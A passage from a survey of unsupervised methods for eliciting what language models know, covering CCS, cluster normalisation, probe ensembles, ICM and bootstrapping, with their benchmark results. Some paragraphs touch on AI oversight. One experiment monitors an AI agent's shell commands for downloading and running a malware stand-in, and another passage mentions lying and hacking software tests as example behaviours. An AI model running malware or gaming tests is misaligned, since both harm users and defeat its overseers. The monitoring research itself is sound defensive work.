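4. Within each group, subtract the average of the x⁺ texts from each x⁺ text, do the same for the x⁻ texts, and rescale. Then train CCS or PCA on the result.

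The averaging in step 2 is meant to protect the truth feature. If a true text adds +1 to the activations and a false one adds −1, every pair averages to zero whichever answer is correct, so the clustering cannot sort the questions by that feature. The added word is the same in both halves of a pair, so averaging does not remove its effect.

Suppose the clustering has put all the shed prompts in one group. The table shows the XOR feature and the truth feature for the four kinds of text in that group, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

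| Review | Prompt ends in | XOR | XOR, normalised in group | Truth | Truth, normalised in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ |
| Positive | negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Negative | positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Negative | negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 1 | +½ |

Within the group, the XOR carries the same information as the answer word, so subtracting the averages removes both. Truth remains because the group contains positive and negative reviews in equal numbers. The same happens in the banana group, so a probe trained on the two groups together can no longer find the distractor.

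On film reviews with random words added, this method raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels got 94%. With Alice's stated opinion in the prompt, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA only rose from 68% to 69%. The gains with random words held up across six small models. With Alice's opinion, the gains were smaller, and Phi-2 did worse with the method than without it. Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only in training and normalised the test reviews in the ordinary way, so the improvement came from a better probe and not from removing the distractor at test time.

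A weakness of the method is that it relies on the average of a pair having no information about the answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. The truth of the completed text does cancel out, but both halves contain the same review and therefore the same sentiment, which determines the right answer. If the clustering sorted the reviews into positive and negative, every "positive" text in the first group would be true, and subtracting the average would remove the information about truth along with the answer word. The accuracies of around 80% suggest that this did not usually happen on film reviews, but a user without labels would have no easy way of knowing whether it had happened on another dataset.

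The planted distractors are also close to the ideal case for clustering, because each prompt contains one of two words, which split the prompts into two equal groups. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on a less tidy distractor, a casual remark that a professor had reached a certain answer to a maths problem, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. They do not explain why, but the remark may form no visible groups, because the professor's number is different in every prompt and misleads only by matching one of the two solutions. They did not run the method on the political statements or the news comments, where it might have done better, since a statement's political leaning is the same in both halves of a pair.

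Laurito and colleagues say plainly that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. To mark this limit, they repeated the 2023 comparison of a plain prompt, a prompt asking for a literal reading and a prompt about Professor Smith. They used a dataset called CommonClaim, because they thought many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous. The accuracies on Mistral-7B were as follows:

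| Method | Default prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation made no difference, as one would expect, because the instructions are the same for every question and create no groups. The labelled probe, in the last row, did equally well with all three prompts, which suggests that Mistral-7B had the same information each time and that the wording changed only how salient it was. This is evidence against explaining the 2023 result by supposing that the instructions helped the model to judge the answers better.

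### A different loss

An earlier attempt changed the loss. Fry and colleagues published theirs in 2023, before the distractor experiments, and wanted to understand CCS more than to protect it. For a direction in the activations, they measured the average squared distance between the two halves of a pair, σ_d², and the average squared size of the sum of the two halves, σ_m², which is large when the midpoint moves around. Their loss was

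(λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. A low loss requires a large distance and a stable midpoint. The gain of about 4 points over CCS came from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input, while CCS remained slightly better on the part that writes the output.

Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose λ, though they suggested that a few labelled examples might be enough. The loss would not have helped with a distractor. In the invented example with two features, the halves of each pair are exact opposites, so σ_m² is zero in every direction. For any λ below 1, the loss is then lowest in the direction where the distance is greatest. PCA finds the same direction, which is the distractor if the distractor varies more than truth.

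### Combining many probes and adding easy labels

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested two more possible remedies. One is ensembling, which collects many candidate probes. Truth may be only the third or twentieth most salient feature in a dataset, but the collection might still include a probe for it. The other remedy adds labels from an easy task to unsupervised training on the hard one, so that the easy labels rule out irrelevant features.

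Each ensemble is a weighted sum of the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes are either random directions or the leading principal components of the contrast differences, of which ordinary PCA uses only the first. The researchers set the weights in two ways. In consensus weighting, they add probes to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise, which stops the probes from cancelling one another. This rule is a kind of majority vote, and it does not favour truth over another feature that many of the probes pick up.

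The alternative uses the easy labels to weight the probes. Each probe ranks the labelled number comparisons, and its AUROC on them determines its weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. A component that tracks political leaning should be useless for comparing numbers, so it should get little weight.

A third version trains a single probe to minimize the sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons.

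Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR, though they still followed toxicity in the news comments. Weighting with the easy labels may not be why they did better on LIAR, because Canavan and colleagues report that exception for such ensembles in general. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that those with the largest spread would not dominate the sum, but this lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor's remark.

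Easy labels can help by themselves when the other training data are heavily imbalanced. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten shell commands run by an AI agent. In some sequences, the agent downloaded and executed a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that were mostly or entirely safe, as real monitoring data would be. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained only on easy labels from number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. The imbalance could not affect the easy-label probe because it was not trained on those sequences. But on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced data.

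Canavan and colleagues concluded that the remedies sometimes beat the older methods but solved none of the problems reliably. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model or stricter consistency rules. A reader had asked the team whether a minimal fix that passed the latest benchmarks would be good enough. One researcher replied that they would welcome a method that solved 90% of the problem on stress tests, including tests built by other people. The researcher added that training on easy questions alone would not achieve this, because it does not work well when the hard questions differ too much from the easy ones.

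### Searching for labels that predict one another

Another line of work replaces the probe. In 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which has a language model label a dataset and then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. It uses the model's predictions of the next word, not its activations. The search looks for labels with a high value of

U = α·P − I

P measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label at a time, show the model all the other labelled examples, and take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms over all the examples. I is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to one sum both marked true. The constant α sets the weight given to P, and the experiments started with α at 50.

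Suppose the dataset contains four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking software tests. If exactly one claim in each pair must be true, there are four possible sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless will predict the same for correct code.

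No one can try every set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with eight examples and random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model thinks most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. ICM keeps the new set if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, which helps it escape from poor solutions, but it does so less often as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept at the first step and less than 1% after 60 steps. Each label took two to four steps on average.

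Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on human-provided labels, using base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the rest:

| Dataset | Task | CCS | ICM | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Is this maths solution correct? | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | Is this answer true? | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Alpaca | Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53% | 68% | 66% |

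The Alpaca labels in the last column came from one crowdworker per example, and the test labels came from a vote of four people. The comparison somewhat favored CCS, because the researchers reported its best layer and the better of its two directions.

They then applied a faster variant to Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. Reinforcement learning with this reward model turned the base model into a chat assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one built from the company's own human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model trained in the usual way, so they measure agreement with human-based training as much as quality. In direct tests of the reward models for Claude 4 Sonnet, the one trained on 5,000 human labels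 did better on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

Wen and colleagues also respond to the 2023 critics. They accept the argument that CCS often cannot find knowledge because many other prominent features are also logically consistent, and they say that mutual predictability addresses this. Their tests partly support the claim. Removing the consistency term from ICM reduced accuracy only slightly on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every example the same label. As with CCS, consistency mostly rules out useless solutions, and something else determines which feature the method finds.

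But mutual predictability does not rule out a distractor either. If someone labelled the LIAR statements "true" when they were left-wing and "false" when they were right-wing, a model could predict each label from the others very well. ICM adds a description of the task, so the model should find labels predictable when they match its understanding of the question. It failed with poems about the sun because the desired concept had no connection to that understanding. Wen and colleagues conclude more generally that the algorithm cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. They did not test it on prompts with a planted distractor.

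*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models work. It treats them as ways of maximising coherence, which is the joint likelihood of all of a model's answers. The most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description for someone who already has the pretrained model. The paper's main theorem is that a model improves itself in this way when the probabilities it assigns closely approximate the process that generates the data. In the context of the CCS dispute, this condition is demanding, because a model trained on human text will also have learned to assign high probability to popular mistakes, and in those cases the coherent answer may be the popular mistake.

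### A cheaper version, and trouble repeating the original

Bootstrapping, the method that followed political leaning on LIAR, came out of an attempt to find out which parts of ICM matter. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested those parts separately. Five of the paper's six researchers, including Shrivastava, Canavan and Roger, also worked on the later stress tests.

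Their baseline put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of using correct labels. Much of what looks like eliciting knowledge in such experiments is therefore the model learning what kind of answer the task requires. Random labels were less effective on maths, reaching about 61% against 68% for correct labels.

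Bootstrapping and consistency, two parts of ICM, accounted for most of the rest. To keep labels consistent on a maths problem, for example, the procedure marks the solution the model is most confident in as true, along with any that reach the same number, and marks the others false. Combining the two parts recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompts and 91–99% with fine-tuning. The combination also needs far less compute than ICM, which rereads all the labelled examples each time it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of their number. Labelling 256 examples with ICM took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

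Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be a fair fix, because finding the peak requires the correct labels.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule relied on the correct labels, because it required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if both were true or both were false. A model that recognised one answer as obviously false would then get the question's other false answers right without having to judge them. Since ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the consistency rule, the leak probably does not explain most of its 28-point lead over CCS,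 but it makes the 91% hard to interpret.

Training on correct labels gained roughly 10 points when the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to about 30,000, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues also described their datasets as idealised, with balanced answers and no feature more salient than the right one. They saw no strong reason to expect their methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, because a wrong human belief can be both consistent and salient. The 2023 team had raised the same objection.

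A comparison in an appendix makes ICM look more similar to CCS. The team built a probe that reads activations, as CCS does, but uses ICM's principle of mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS on several datasets and was often close to a probe trained with labels. The team's explanation is that both methods look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. ICM's large lead over CCS in the 2025 study may therefore come more from prompts full of examples and from fine-tuning than from a better criterion for truth.

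### How practice changed

In the online discussion with Marks, Rohin Shah of the 2023 team said he liked linear probes and thought contrast pairs useful, but would basically always train the probes with labels because he saw no great reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better. The quirky-model experiments fit this preference, since their best probe used both contrast pairs and labels. The published lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues stress-tested in 2026 also learned from labelled data. Labels do not remove the underlying problem, as the probe that learned obedience showed, but they give the builder some control over which features the probe can follow.

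Neither the DeepMind team nor the inventors of CCS seem to have published a full retrospective. The closest is the ICM paper, which Burns wrote with several others, including Roger and Marks, who had both questioned his method. It calls CCS one of the most representative works on unsupervised elicitation, but says that CCS beat direct answers only moderately, did much worse than training with labels, and had been studied in "simple toy settings". Burns thus co-wrote an assessment close to that of his critics, while still working on getting answers from models without labels.

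CCS is now used mainly as a baseline. It appears in the comparisons in the elicitation studies and is one of the detectors in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The benchmark's version keeps the original loss and the original way of choosing among runs but, unlike the 2023 experiments, penalises large weights. It also uses the training labels to decide which end of the score means "hallucination", so it needs some labels even though CCS is an unsupervised method.

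Some researchers use CCS as more than a baseline. Canavan and colleagues include the CCS loss in a hybrid probe and use easy labels to guide it. Schouten and Bloem use CCS to find out which variables a model uses and where it stores them. They consider the lack of labels an advantage for this purpose, because the method does not assume that the model and its human labellers agree on what is true. Their eigenvalue method does not depend on random starts, and it ranks directions, so researchers can also inspect alternatives to the strongest feature. This ranking is close to the list of candidates that Burns had in mind in 2022, although researchers still need outside information to decide which candidate is truth.
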